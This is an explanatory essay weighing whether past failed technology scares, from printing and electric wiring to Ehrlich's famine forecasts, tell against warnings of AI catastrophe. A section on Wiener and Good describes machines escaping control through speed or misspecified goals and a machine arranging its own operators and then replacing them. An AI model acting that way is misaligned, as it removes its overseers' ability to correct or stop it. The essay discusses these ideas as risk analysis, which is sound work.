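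The probability falls below its starting point only if safe technologies attract more alarm than dangerous ones. A reader of Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, made almost exactly this claim. The reader wrote that what people predict usually doesn't happen and that big events are usually ones nobody predicted, so a prediction of AI doom should make doom seem less likely.

This is consistent, but it implies that a lack of alarm is evidence of danger. If people raise the alarm about 60% of safe technologies and only 20% of dangerous ones, an alarm lowers the probability of danger from 1% to about 0.3%, while silence raises it to about 2%. A technology that nobody fears would then be roughly six times as likely to be dangerous as one that people raise the alarm about. Yet few sceptics would become more worried about AI if Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had been wrong to fear it.

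In this model, a record of failure is still evidence about how readily people panic. The chance of 20 false alarms in a row is 82% if people fear 90% of safe technologies, 55% if they fear 30%, and under 4% if they fear only 5%. Someone who has heard the AI alarm and thinks these three rates equally likely should put the chance that AI is dangerous at 6.4%. After learning that the previous 20 alarms were all false, they should lower it to 2.1%.

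A fall of two-thirds is substantial, and writers concerned about AI risk who treat the historical record as worthless are ignoring it. But no number of further false alarms would take the estimate below the model's initial 1%.

#### Acting on a few percent

These figures show what someone reasoning from the record could believe about the risk from AI, but they don't measure the risk itself. Several of those beliefs would justify some action.

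The cheap precaution in the earlier example, which cost 1% of a year's world output, was worth taking if the risk was above 0.2%. Laplace's estimate of 4.5% is more than twenty times that threshold, and even the 1% that remains if the alarm is useless is five times the threshold. Haldane's estimate is almost exactly at the threshold after 20 failures and well below it after 100. After 20 failures, none of the estimates reaches the 10% needed to justify the precaution that cost half a year's output. A probability of a few percent can therefore justify cheap precautions but not very expensive ones.

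Such sums go wrong at the extremes, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. In the original thought experiment, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so large that handing the wallet over looks worthwhile, however unlikely he is to be telling the truth. One Astral Codex Ten reader thought people who worry about even a 1% chance of AI doom were making this mistake. Another replied that a 1% chance comes up about once in a hundred times, and that people seriously track asteroids whose chance of hitting the Earth soon is far lower.

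The first reader answered that asteroids have hit the Earth before, whereas nobody has any idea how likely an AI catastrophe is. That is a reasonable objection to stating a precise probability, but it applies equally to premise 4, because someone who has no idea how likely a disaster is can't know that the chance is negligible.

### The "coffeepocalypse"

Columnists often cite far fewer than 20 cases, and sometimes only one. According to algon33, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and a prominent sceptic of the danger, has compared the fear of AI doom to old fears about coffee. In a 2024 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander responded to a social media thread that made a similar comparison, which he called a "coffeepocalypse". The argument was that people once worried about coffee and it turned out to be fine, so AI will be fine too.

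Alexander mocked the argument by comparing it to the claim that AI must be a kind of fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut were fish. But he also seriously tried to work out what a story about one failed panic could prove.

The argument from failed predictions could prove that warnings are sometimes wrong, but this refutes only someone who is completely certain of doom, and few people are. Alexander pointed out that one person winning the lottery doesn't give anyone else much reason to expect to win.

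Columnists might instead tell the story to remind readers of the many other panics that came to nothing, such as those over marijuana and violent video games. Alexander replied that he could list dangers that people underestimated until they had done great harm, including tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin. Reminding readers of one list is useful only if that kind of mistake is more common, and he thought nobody had shown which kind is. Even showing that false alarms are more common would not be enough, because ignoring a real danger can do far more harm.

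The coffee story could also be one small piece of evidence among many. Alexander's argument here depends on how the person telling the story found it. If someone drew an old fear at random from a complete list and it turned out to be baseless, that would be slight evidence that most fears are baseless. But someone looking for a baseless fear will find one whether such fears make up 10% of the list or 90%, so their example is almost no evidence of how common baseless fears are.

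This objection applies to long lists too, and it may be the most damaging one to premise 2. Laplace's rule assumes that nobody chose the cases because of how they turned out. If a columnist searches for failed predictions, finds 20 and enters them in the formula as 20 failures and no successes, the search method guaranteed the zero. If a fair search found one success alongside the 20 failures, the rule would give the next prediction a 2 in 23 chance (8.7%) of coming true, nearly double the original figure.

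People disagree about whether a fair search would find a prediction of doom that came true. Alexander names the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS as mass deaths that people had prophesied. One reader said that a sceptic he knew would reject all three because nobody predicted them far enough ahead. The answer depends on what counts as a prediction of doom. A columnist who excludes short-range warnings and deaths in the millions from the successes must also exclude them from the failures, which would remove the panic over coffee and most of the others in the usual lists.

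Even the coffee example is not a clear case of a failed prediction. According to Alexander, kings feared that coffee houses would foster revolution, and people did later use them to organise the Glorious Revolution in England and the French Revolution.

Alexander admitted that people on his own side use the same kind of argument. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who takes AI risk seriously, likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how a nuclear chain reaction could do it. Alexander had found this a helpful warning against being too sure that superintelligence is impossible. But it is a single story, and Russell chose it because the sceptic was wrong, so it is no better evidence that superintelligence is coming than the coffee example is evidence that AI is safe.

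### Demanding more from the next forecaster

Alexander ended his essay still unsure what people who use the coffee argument are thinking. Several Astral Codex Ten readers offered a better version of the argument than the one he had attacked.

One reader wrote that people have made dire predictions about almost every new technology, partly because it is so hard to prove that anything new is safe, and that nearly all of those predictions were mostly or completely wrong. He concluded that a person who hears that AI could kill everyone should start by assuming that it almost certainly won't, but should still consider evidence about AI. He considered putting the burden of proof entirely on those who predict calamity, but wasn't sure he would.

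This is a good defence, and the alarm model gives a rough estimate of its strength. If 20 false alarms lower the probability from 6.4% to 2.1%, a forecaster needs evidence that favours danger over safety by about three times as much to bring the listener to the probability they would have reached without those alarms. Moving someone from 1% to 10% takes evidence that is 11 times as likely to appear if AI is dangerous as if it is safe. That is demanding, but good evidence can meet it. A columnist who won't look at the evidence is setting a standard that no evidence could meet.

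Another reader defended people who decline to follow the arguments. He quoted Alexander's account of reading Immanuel Velikovsky, a writer of pseudohistory. Alexander had found the book obviously correct, then the rebuttals, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. A layperson who reads both sides on AI can end up in the same position. One side must have made a mistake, but the layperson can't find it, so relies instead on the fact that many people have predicted the end of the world and it hasn't happened.

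Most people have to reason like this about most subjects, and it is more sensible than believing the last book they read. It gives a busy reader a reason to stay close to their initial probability. It is a worse excuse for a columnist who declares the danger imaginary, because the columnist claims to know which side made the mistake.

Landau-Taylor argues in Palladium that readers should hold out for a full argument with no critical step missing, including the step from a possible disaster to an imminent one. He cites researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2020 analysis of when AI might transform the world, which assumed a path it called "relatively unrealistic" because that path was simpler to analyse. He also cites "AI 2027", a widely read scenario published in 2025. "AI 2027" later added a note that 2027 was only its single most likely year for human-level AI, and that the median estimates of the people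 who wrote it ranged from 2028 to 2032.

A warning can be useful without naming a date, though vague dates do protect forecasters from ever being wrong. Repeating a warning also isn't the same as failing repeatedly. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024) gives the example of a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg might not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg, and dies.

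Laplace's rule would count the three safe doses as three failed predictions and give the next dose a 20% chance of causing harm. But the rule assumes that the cases are alike, and each dose was larger than the last. Similarly, the fact that today's AI systems haven't killed everyone is only weak evidence that much more capable ones won't.

The patient's complaint would be fair if the doctor had sounded more certain. A doctor who gave each dose a 10% chance of causing harm should expect three safe doses in a row about 73% of the time. At 90% per dose, that should happen only once in a thousand times, and the patient would be right to switch doctors. So it is reasonable to ask people who warn about AI to attach probabilities to what they expect from the next generation of systems, because their predictions could then be checked against the results.

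Some forecasters have done this, though for AI's progress rather than for catastrophe. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies predictions, ran a tournament with 169 people, including experts on particular risks and superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate forecasts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with the scores that AI systems later reached on tests of competition mathematics, general academic knowledge and the comprehension of long texts. The experts had given those results probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, in that order, and the superforecasters had given them 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%.

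The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate across the 38 questions settled by mid-2025. But on these three tests both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters, who had the best forecasting records, underestimated it most. Three tests are a small sample, and high scores on them don't show that AI is dangerous. The results still bear on premise 3, because a sceptic who wants stronger evidence from people with a history of predicting doom should want it just as much from people who predict that AI will soon stop improving.

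## What people feared from printing, electricity and computers

Premise 1 groups the warning about AI with earlier fears of technology, but people have feared new machines for different reasons. Some expected a machine to destroy a way of life they valued, and they could be right even if it never hurt anyone. Others expected accidents, or thought people would use the machine to do harm. A very few have thought machines could wipe out humanity or take control of it, and only they feared the kind of harm that "AI catastrophic risk" refers to.

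| Technology | Loss of a way of life | Accidents and misuse | End of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing, from the 1450s | Monks stop copying books by hand | Heresy, indecent books, paper that rots | No prominent warning |
| Electricity, 1880s | Overhead wires spoil the streets | Electrocution and fire | No prominent warning |
| Computers, 1950s and 1960s | Factory work disappears | Government surveillance, automated war | Machines take control or exterminate people |

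### Printing

The best-known critic of printing is Johannes Trithemius, abbot of the Benedictine monastery at Sponheim in Germany. In 1492, nearly forty years after Gutenberg printed his Bible, Trithemius wrote a treatise in praise of copying by hand. He told his monks that anyone who thought cheap printed books made copying pointless was trying to hide his laziness. He also expected writing on parchment to last a thousand years and a printed book on paper two hundred at most, according to the translation on the website History of Information.

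Trithemius was wrong about paper, since people can still read the paper copies of Gutenberg's Bible. But his forecast looks less foolish in context, because two sentences later he added, "Only time will tell." Brann writes in *A Monastic Dilemma Posed by the Invention of Printing* that Trithemius saw the press, on balance, as a divinely inspired aid. According to History of Information's *Johannes Trithemius Great Expands his Abbey Library*, he expanded the abbey's collection from 40 works to 2,000 volumes, including both printed books and manuscripts. He had the treatise itself printed in 1494.

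Trithemius mainly wanted to save copying as a religious discipline. Monasteries did give it up, and almost nobody now regrets that.

Other critics worried about what people would read. In Venice in the 1470s a Dominican friar, Filippo de Strata, urged the doge to curb printers, who he thought were corrupting the young with indecent books and ruining honest scribes. In 1515 Pope Leo X forbade anyone to print a book without the Church's approval, because some printers were spreading errors about the faith. Two years later Martin Luther attacked the sale of indulgences, and printers distributed his pamphlets across Germany.

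The fear came true from the pope's point of view, though historians disagree about how much the press contributed. The economic historian Jared Rubin found in 2014 that cities with a press by 1500 were more likely to become Protestant. But Jan Hus's followers in Bohemia had broken with Rome and fought off several crusades in the 1420s, before Gutenberg printed anything. Between Luther's protest and 1648, wars over religion, territory and succession killed millions of Europeans.

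Printers spread instructions for hunting witches, too. Heinrich Kramer, a German inquisitor, published the *Malleus Maleficarum* ("Hammer of Witches") in 1486, and it went through many editions. In 2024 the sociologists Kerice Doten-Snitker, Steven Pfaff and Yuan Hsiao studied several hundred central European cities and found that witch trials became more likely after a manual was published nearby. European courts executed roughly 40,000 to 60,000 people for witchcraft, most of them many decades after Kramer's first edition, so the manuals can't be the whole cause.

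None of these critics expected printing to end humanity. Trithemius, who worried about paper and idle monks, didn't foresee the wars or the witch trials either. Tyler Cowen takes the history of printing as a lesson in how little anyone can foresee. People who list printing among the false alarms compare the fears that a few people wrote down with the benefits that came later, and leave out the serious harms that hardly anyone had feared.

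### Electricity

Some fears of electricity had no basis at all. In Giovanni Verga's 1881 novel *I Malavoglia*, the richest man in a Sicilian fishing village blames a drought on the telegraph wire, because the local pharmacist has told him that it sucks up the rain and carries it away. According to Shells and Pebbles' *Wired Fears* (2024), the scene is a reasonable guide to what villagers believed, because Verga tried to portray the poor realistically. Dialogue in a novel is weak evidence of real beliefs, but if anyone did believe this, it was a completely false alarm.

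The fear in New York eight years later was different. Telephone, telegraph and alarm wires hung over Manhattan's streets alongside lighting cables that carried up to 6,000 volts. The insulation was poor, and defunct companies had left about a third of the wires to decay.

On 11 October 1889 John Feeks, a lineman for the telegraph company Western Union, climbed a pole on a busy street to untangle some wires. He wore no rubber gloves, because telegraph wires normally carried too little voltage to hurt him. But a few blocks away, the wind had blown one against a streetlight cable during the night. Feeks slipped and grabbed a wire. The current killed him in front of a lunchtime crowd, and his body hung there for more than an hour.

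The newspapers then greatly exaggerated the danger. Harper's Weekly warned that a man ringing a doorbell might drop dead at any instant. Thomas Edison said much the same about doorknobs and railings. His company was then selling low-voltage direct current, which competed with the high-voltage alternating current in many streetlight cables. The New York World reported that people were throwing out their telephones.

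The cartoon "An Unrestrained Demon", which still appears in accounts of old technology panics, shows electricity as a spider-like monster that catches people and animals in its wires. Judge magazine published it on 26 October 1889, fifteen days after Feeks died, when New Yorkers would have known exactly which wires the artist meant. Without the date, the cartoon looks like an expression of fear of electricity itself.

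The danger was real, though the counts of deaths are rough. Harold Brown, a New York engineer who campaigned against alternating current with help from Edison's company, collected reports of deaths from electric lighting around the country. In *Letter from Harold P Brown to Thomas Alva Edison*, he counted 10 deaths in 1886, 19 in 1887 and 42 in 1888, and thought these were little more than half of the actual deaths. Four days after Feeks's death, the Worcester Spy, a Massachusetts newspaper, reported that lighting wires were killing two or three men a week. That would be more than 100 a year, compared with 84 if Brown's 1888 count is doubled, although he expected 1889 to be worse.

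Brown wanted the numbers to be high, but he gave names, dates and occupations for most of the recent victims, so other people could check the cases. Six people died in New York in the five weeks ending with Feeks's death. At that rate, about one in 25,000 of the city's 1.5 million people would have been killed in a year. At least four of the six worked for companies that ran the wires, so the risk to a passer-by was lower. But the dead also included a New York fruit dealer and a child in Wichita, Kansas, who was killed by a dangling wire.

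*New York City's First Blackout* (Jonnes, 2004) describes how Mayor Hugh Grant ordered the high-voltage arc lights off, leaving much of Manhattan dark on 14 October. By February 1890, *Electric Lighting*, a newspaper report read in New Zealand, reported that public electric lighting in New York had "utterly collapsed", though the collapse was temporary.

The public's fears proved more accurate than the lighting companies' reassurances. One company had sued to block a law that would have made it bury its cables, arguing that they were perfectly safe. Western Union had won an injunction against moving the wires underground. Chicago and most European cities already required companies to bury high-voltage lines, so the danger was not an unavoidable result of electric lighting. That winter the courts sided with New York, and its crews began cutting down the dangerous wires.

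Fire insurers did much of the remaining work to make electricity safer. They sent an engineer, William Merrill, to inspect the electrical displays at the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago, and in 1894 he founded the testing body that became Underwriters Laboratories. In 1897 insurers, engineers and manufacturers agreed on the first National Electrical Code, a set of rules for safe wiring.

Edison warned in an 1889 article, excerpted on Tesla Universe, that the dangers would multiply many times over as lighting spread. Electricity still kills people, but deaths have grown far more slowly than its use, in large part because officials, engineers and insurers acted on the alarm. The case is therefore a poor example of a false alarm, even though much of what the newspapers printed was nonsense.

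Nobody prominent seems to have thought that electricity would end humanity. The closest example is Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), which Shells and Pebbles cites for its association of electricity with death. But Victor Frankenstein fears creatures with wishes of their own, rather than electricity itself. He agrees to make a companion for his creature, then destroys her because he fears that the pair's descendants could threaten the human species.

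### Computers

The most common fear of early computers was unemployment, and Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did a lot to spread it. While working on an anti-aircraft gun during the Second World War, he had helped to found cybernetics, the study of how machines and living things use feedback to control their behaviour. According to Bynum's *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, Wiener began to write and lecture about the field's social effects soon after the war. In his 1950 book *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he expected an "abrupt and final cessation" of demand for purely repetitive factory labour. He thought the resulting unemployment would make the 1930s look mild.

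In 1966 a US government commission on automation concluded that technology eliminates jobs but not work. Many repetitive factory jobs did disappear over the following decades, and some factory towns never recovered. Norbert Wiener had predicted the direction of this change correctly but was badly wrong about its speed.

People also feared what governments would do with computers. In 1965 a group of social scientists proposed a national data centre to pool federal agencies' records, and at hearings the next year, members of Congress attacked it as a threat to privacy. The government never built the centre, and the Privacy Act of 1974 limited how agencies could use and share personal records. It's hard to say whether the fear was excessive, because the people who feared the centre stopped it from being built.

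Ten years after his book about jobs, Wiener published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), whose argument is much closer to today's warning about AI. He disputed the belief that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it and must therefore always remain under their control. His counterexample was a checkers program that used its past games to adjust the weight it gave to each feature of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer.

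Wiener thought a machine no more intelligent than people could escape their control through speed alone, because it might finish acting before anyone understood what it was doing. He compared its operators to a patient whose muscles are sound but who can't stand up because he can't feel the position of his limbs. Operators with a working off switch might not learn in time that they needed to use it.

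Wiener also worried about the goals people give machines. Engineers who wanted a learning machine to decide when to launch missiles couldn't train it on real nuclear wars, because enough wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity first, so they would use war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine could win by those rules and destroy the country. Wiener argued that anyone who starts a machine they can't interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

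These are early forms of steps 2 and 3 of the modern warning, unintended aims and the failure to correct them in time. But Wiener didn't estimate how likely any of this was, and he relied heavily on stories such as "The Monkey's Paw", in which a talisman grants wishes in horrible ways. Such stories can illustrate a mistake, but they don't show that engineers will make it. The checkers program was better evidence, but it showed only that a machine can outplay its programmer at a game.

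The first step, in which machines design better machines, came from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes with Alan Turing. Good (1965) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by declaring that human survival depended on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of even the cleverest person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

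Writers often quote I. J. Good's remark that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that they usually leave off the condition at the end of Good's sentence, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes an earlier, blunter paper from 1959, in which Good wrote that the explosion could lead to a utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing was to give machines the aim of serving people. By 1970 he was explaining that a power switch might not be enough, because the machine could recommend its own operators, make sure they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. He hoped people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by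 1980.

In 1998, aged 82, Good wrote a biographical note that Barrat later found among his papers. He now suspected that the word "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

SuperintelligenceRecord, a website that collects failed predictions, lists a different sentence from the 1965 paper, in which Good predicted that people would more probably than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. The quotation is genuine, and no one built the machine in that time. But the entry stops before the part about an intelligence explosion, and it places Good at a Virginia university that he didn't join until 1967.

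The failure is also less serious than it looks, because Good got a date wrong rather than predicting a catastrophe that never came. If "more probable than not" meant 60%, he should have expected four in ten such forecasts to be wrong. In the same paper he guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably use vast artificial neural circuitry, and today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks.

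Neither man was voicing a public panic. Wiener complained that many people had "pooh-poohed" the dangers. He traced concern about them back to the English writer Samuel Butler, who in 1863 predicted that machines would one day rule the world and called for people to destroy every one of them. Lewis blames the fear of uncontrolled science on films made after 1945, which can't have influenced Butler. But many of the early entries in Muehlhauser's timeline are novels, plays or brief speculations, and they don't amount to a sustained case that the danger was real.

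Wiener and Good were mostly warning about machines that nobody had built yet, so the absence of a catastrophe since the 1960s is little evidence of whether they were right. A columnist who cites computers as an example of a fear that did not come true must therefore mean the fear about jobs or privacy.

### Losses that people stopped minding

In October 2025, algon33 argued that many people on the usual lists of failed doomsayers had been right. Machines did put textile workers out of work, and television and the internet damaged people's ability to read complex works. Socrates supposedly warned that books would weaken people's memories, and few educated people can now recite an epic poem.

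The Socrates example is slightly inaccurate. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story in which an Egyptian king makes this complaint about writing, not books.

algon33 admits that critics got many details wrong. They said coffee houses would destroy society, when a better forecast would have been that rebels would meet there. They also missed benefits that algon33 thinks were worth the losses. But that is a judgement by someone who grew up afterwards. People in the ancient world might think modern lives impoverished, because so few people sing together for entertainment and children no longer roam alone. A reader of Transformer, a newsletter about AI, made a similar point. People accept an old technology because they were born after it arrived, and humanity never collectively decided that it was a good idea.

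Trithemius fits this account well. He valued a kind of work that printing ended, and people who have never done that work don't miss it. Other examples are weaker. For instance, algon33 asserts that television and the internet destroyed the ability to read difficult books, but offers no evidence of how much reading declined or why. The examples are also hand-picked, like the columnists', so they can't show how often doomsayers are right.

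The obvious objection is that losing epic poetry is very different from extinction. People who lost an old way of life had children who grew up with the new one and often preferred it, but extinction would leave nobody to adapt. A correct prediction that memorisation would decline therefore does not support a warning that AI will kill everyone.

This is a good objection, but it weakens the columnists' comparison just as much. If the fear of printing is too unlike the fear of extinction to support the AI warning, it is also too unlike it to discredit the warning. Suppose a columnist lists 20 failed predictions, only four of which were about the end of humanity. Based on those four, Laplace's rule gives the next such prediction a 1 in 6 chance of coming true, compared with 1 in 22 based on all 20. The estimate rises because the columnist has less relevant evidence, not because AI has become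 more dangerous.

A sceptic can still reasonably use the other 16 to argue that people exaggerate whatever they fear. The New Yorkers who threw out their telephones are a good example. But people can also exaggerate a real danger, as those New Yorkers did.

The contrast is less sharp if people survive but permanently lose control of their future to machines. Their grandchildren might not miss self-government any more than people today miss reciting epics. Whether that would make the loss acceptable is a question about values, which can't be answered from the history of technology. One clear difference is that these people could not regain control, while a monastery that regretted giving up its scribes could train new ones.

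## The failed forecast of mass starvation

Overpopulation is the columnists' strongest case. Trithemius worried about paper and idle monks, whereas Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford University, wrongly predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve within about ten years. Ehrlich was also a serious scientist. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, credits him and Peter Raven with the concept of coevolution, in which two closely connected species each evolve in response to the other.

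Ehrlich published *The Population Bomb* in May 1968. Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation* describes it as a quickly written, cheaply bound paperback. His wife Anne co-wrote it, but the publisher kept her name off the cover, according to The Spectator Australia's *Paul Ehrlich’s bad ideas won’t go away* (2026). The book opened with the claim that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over". It predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s despite any new emergency programmes, and that nothing could now prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. The book sold over two million copies, and Ehrlich appeared on *The Tonight Show* more than 20 times, according to Vox's *The man who bet against humanity — and lost* (2026).

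Ehrlich was more cautious further into the book. American Vision, a conservative Christian group, quotes a passage from the first edition in which he wrote that the existing level of misery would last perhaps two more decades if the optimists were right, and that massive famines would come "certainly by the early 1980's" if the pessimists were right. He thought most of the evidence favoured the pessimists and that people should plan as if they were right. That is a defensible way to plan for a disaster, but on the opening page he had stated the assumption as a fact.

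His forecasts grew more extreme as he became famous. In 1970 he said that 100 to 200 million people a year would starve to death over the next ten years, the line that Issues & Insights set beside Coxon's. His forecast implied at least a billion deaths, more than a quarter of everyone then alive. He also said that India could never feed 200 million more people, but its population has since grown by more than 800 million.

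### What happened instead

Famines became far less deadly. This table adds up the midpoint estimates in Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013), spreading each famine's deaths evenly over the years it lasted.

| Decade | Famine deaths | Deadliest famines |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 8.9 million | China |
| 1960s | 16.6 million | China |
| 1970s | 3.4 million | Cambodia, Bangladesh |
| 1980s | 1.3 million | Ethiopia |
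| 1990s | 1.5 million | Congo, North Korea |
| 2000s | 2.8 million | Congo |

The totals are rough. Estimates for the Congo range from under one million to 5.4 million, and the list in the World Peace Foundation's *Historic Famines* (2024) adds up to about 4 million deaths for the 1970s. Even by that count, the forecast of "hundreds of millions" was too high by a factor of at least about 50.

The famines that did occur mostly didn't fit Ehrlich's explanation. In Cambodia, the Khmer Rouge government starved its own people. In Bangladesh in 1974, floods led people to expect a shortage, and panic buying raised prices although food per person had not dropped significantly. The famine researcher Alex de Waal attributes three-quarters of famine deaths to political decisions (*A new book by a Fletcher research professor details the history*, Tufts Now, 2018).

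Ehrlich countered the low famine figures in 2009 by estimating that 200 to 300 million people had died of hunger since 1968, according to Wikipedia's entry on *The Population Bomb*. His estimate includes deaths from long-term malnutrition outside famines, which the table leaves out, but it covers forty years instead of ten. He had also predicted a rise in the world's death rate, which includes deaths from all causes. Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* reports that the rate fell from 12 per 1,000 people in 1968 to 8 in 2023. A change in the ages of the population could cause some of that fall, but life expectancy also rose, from 57 years to 73.

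Farmers increased the food supply faster than the population grew. Average daily calories per person have risen by more than a third since the 1960s. Norman Borlaug, an American plant breeder working in Mexico, developed short, sturdy wheat that could hold up heavy heads of grain when farmers gave it more fertiliser and water. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. William Gaud, the head of the US foreign aid agency, named the rise in harvests the Green Revolution in March 1968, two months before Ehrlich's book came out. Ehrlich admitted in Publishers Weekly's *PW Talks with Paul and Anne Ehrlich* that the Green Revolution had been more successful than he expected.

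Even if plant breeders averted mass starvation, Ehrlich was wrong to call it unavoidable. He had said that no crash programme could work. Borlaug started breeding wheat in the 1940s, long before Ehrlich's book, so he did not begin in response to its warning. Borlaug did take the danger seriously. When he accepted the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970, he said the new crops could feed the world for about three decades, and that people also had to curb population growth.

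The average number of children per woman also fell, from about five in the late 1960s to fewer than 2.5 now. Our World in Data attributes the decline to people choosing smaller families as incomes, health and education improved. Moss (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich's Population Predictions Were Wrong. And Harmful*, describes the opposite worry in countries such as Singapore and South Korea, which have shrinking workforces and extremely low birth rates.

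### The bet on five metals

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon challenged Ehrlich to a bet on the prices of raw materials. Simon expected them to fall in the long run, because whenever a material became expensive, people would use less of it, look for more, recycle it or invent a substitute. He let Ehrlich choose the materials and the period. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose five metals (chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten) and a period of ten years.

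According to Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025), Simon and Ehrlich put $200 on each of five metals at September 1980 prices, $1,000 in total. Simon would pay Ehrlich the difference if the basket cost more in September 1990, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich would pay Simon if it cost less. All five metals became cheaper, and in October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

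According to Reason, the basket's price had fallen by more than half. But Pooley and Tupy (2020), in *Luck or insight*, put the fall at 36% after inflation. Their figure is consistent with the amount of Ehrlich's cheque if he paid in 1990 dollars. Consumer prices had risen by about 58%, so a $1,000 basket that kept pace with inflation would have cost about $1,580, and 36% of that is about $570.

Simon was lucky in the decade he bet on. In *Luck or skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) reran the bet for all 99 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of them, and the actual period, 1980 to 1990, was one of Ehrlich's 15 worst. Pooley and Tupy instead priced the metals in hours of blue-collar work and found that Simon would have won 54.2% of 110 periods. The original contract cancelled the bet if the United States was at war when it ended, so they also ran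 the comparison without years when the country was at war. Simon would have won 69.9% of the remaining periods.

The hours of work needed to buy a metal are a good measure of what people can afford, but they can fall because wages rise, even if the metal is no easier to find. The wager's outcome also depends on the dates chosen. *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* (Kirchner, 2025) found that Simon would also have won the 1980s with a basket of 42 commodities, but that a boom in China later pushed several of Ehrlich's metals above their 1980 prices.

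Ten years of metal prices can't show whether resources will eventually run out, let alone whether people will starve. The longer record is better evidence, and it supports Simon. The world produces 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel a year as it did in 1900, yet inflation-adjusted prices have changed little.

Losing the bet didn't change Ehrlich's mind. According to the environmental scientist Donella Meadows, he compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says, as he passes the tenth floor, that things are going well so far. Ehrlich was right that avoiding disaster so far doesn't rule out a later one. But things would also go well if there were no danger, so assessing his forecast requires checking whether conditions were getting worse, and in 1990 people were living longer and eating more than they had in 1968.

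### What the forecast left out

An earlier forecast made Ehrlich's mistake in a purer form. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, revisits a prediction by Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois. They fitted a curve to past estimates of the world's population:

population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

In the formula, the population approaches infinity as the year approaches 2026.87, or 13 November 2026. The formula gives 6.9 billion people for 2000, not far above the actual figure of about 6.1 billion. For 2025 it gives 96 billion, when the world had about 8.2 billion. The formula was fairly accurate for forty years and then far too high, because it did not account for parents choosing to have fewer children.

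Ehrlich also gave too much weight to population growth. The world's population was growing by about 2% a year in 1968. At that rate, food per person would have fallen by 18% in twenty years if food production had grown by 1% a year, but risen by 10% if it had grown by 2.5%. The forecast therefore depended as much on food production as on population growth, and Ehrlich misjudged both.

Ehrlich also missed that scarcity rewards people who relieve it. When grain is expensive, a farmer earns more by planting better seed, and a trader earns more by bringing grain from places that have plenty. The Washington Free Beacon's *Insect-ifying Humanity* blames his training, arguing that he applied the biology of insects to people. Unlike farmers, insects can't respond to a food shortage by breeding better crops.

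### Sterilisation by force

Ehrlich wanted governments to limit births through incentives and penalties, or "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail". According to The American Spectator's *The Horrific Legacy of Paul Ehrlich*, he considered a scheme in the book in which a government would sterilise everyone and ration the antidote, but set it aside because scientists hadn't done the research. *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (Demsas, 2026) recounts that he also wanted the United States to send helicopters and surgical instruments to help India sterilise men who already had several children.

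In 1976 and 1977 the Indian government sterilised more than 8 million people, and officials sometimes withheld ration cards from those who refused. From 1980, China limited most families to one child. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Cruelty Is the Point* credits Ehrlich with inspiring that policy and cites an estimate of 20 million "missing girls", largely the result of sex-selective abortion and infanticide.

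Ehrlich was only one of the causes, and perhaps not the main one. India had run a national family-planning programme since 1952, and Chinese officials relied on projections by Song Jian, a missile scientist who had come across European work on limits to growth. Still, Ehrlich openly supported coercion, and his fame helped make it respectable. Birth rates also fell steeply in countries that never used force. Of the columnists' examples, this one best supports their claim that acting on a false alarm does harm.

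### Ehrlich's words beside Yudkowsky's

In March 2023, the Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about old fears of new things, compared Ehrlich with Yudkowsky, who called in TIME the same week for an indefinite halt to AI development. *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (McKenzie, 2023) opened with Ehrlich's sentence "Sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come" and suggested that readers might take it for Yudkowsky's.

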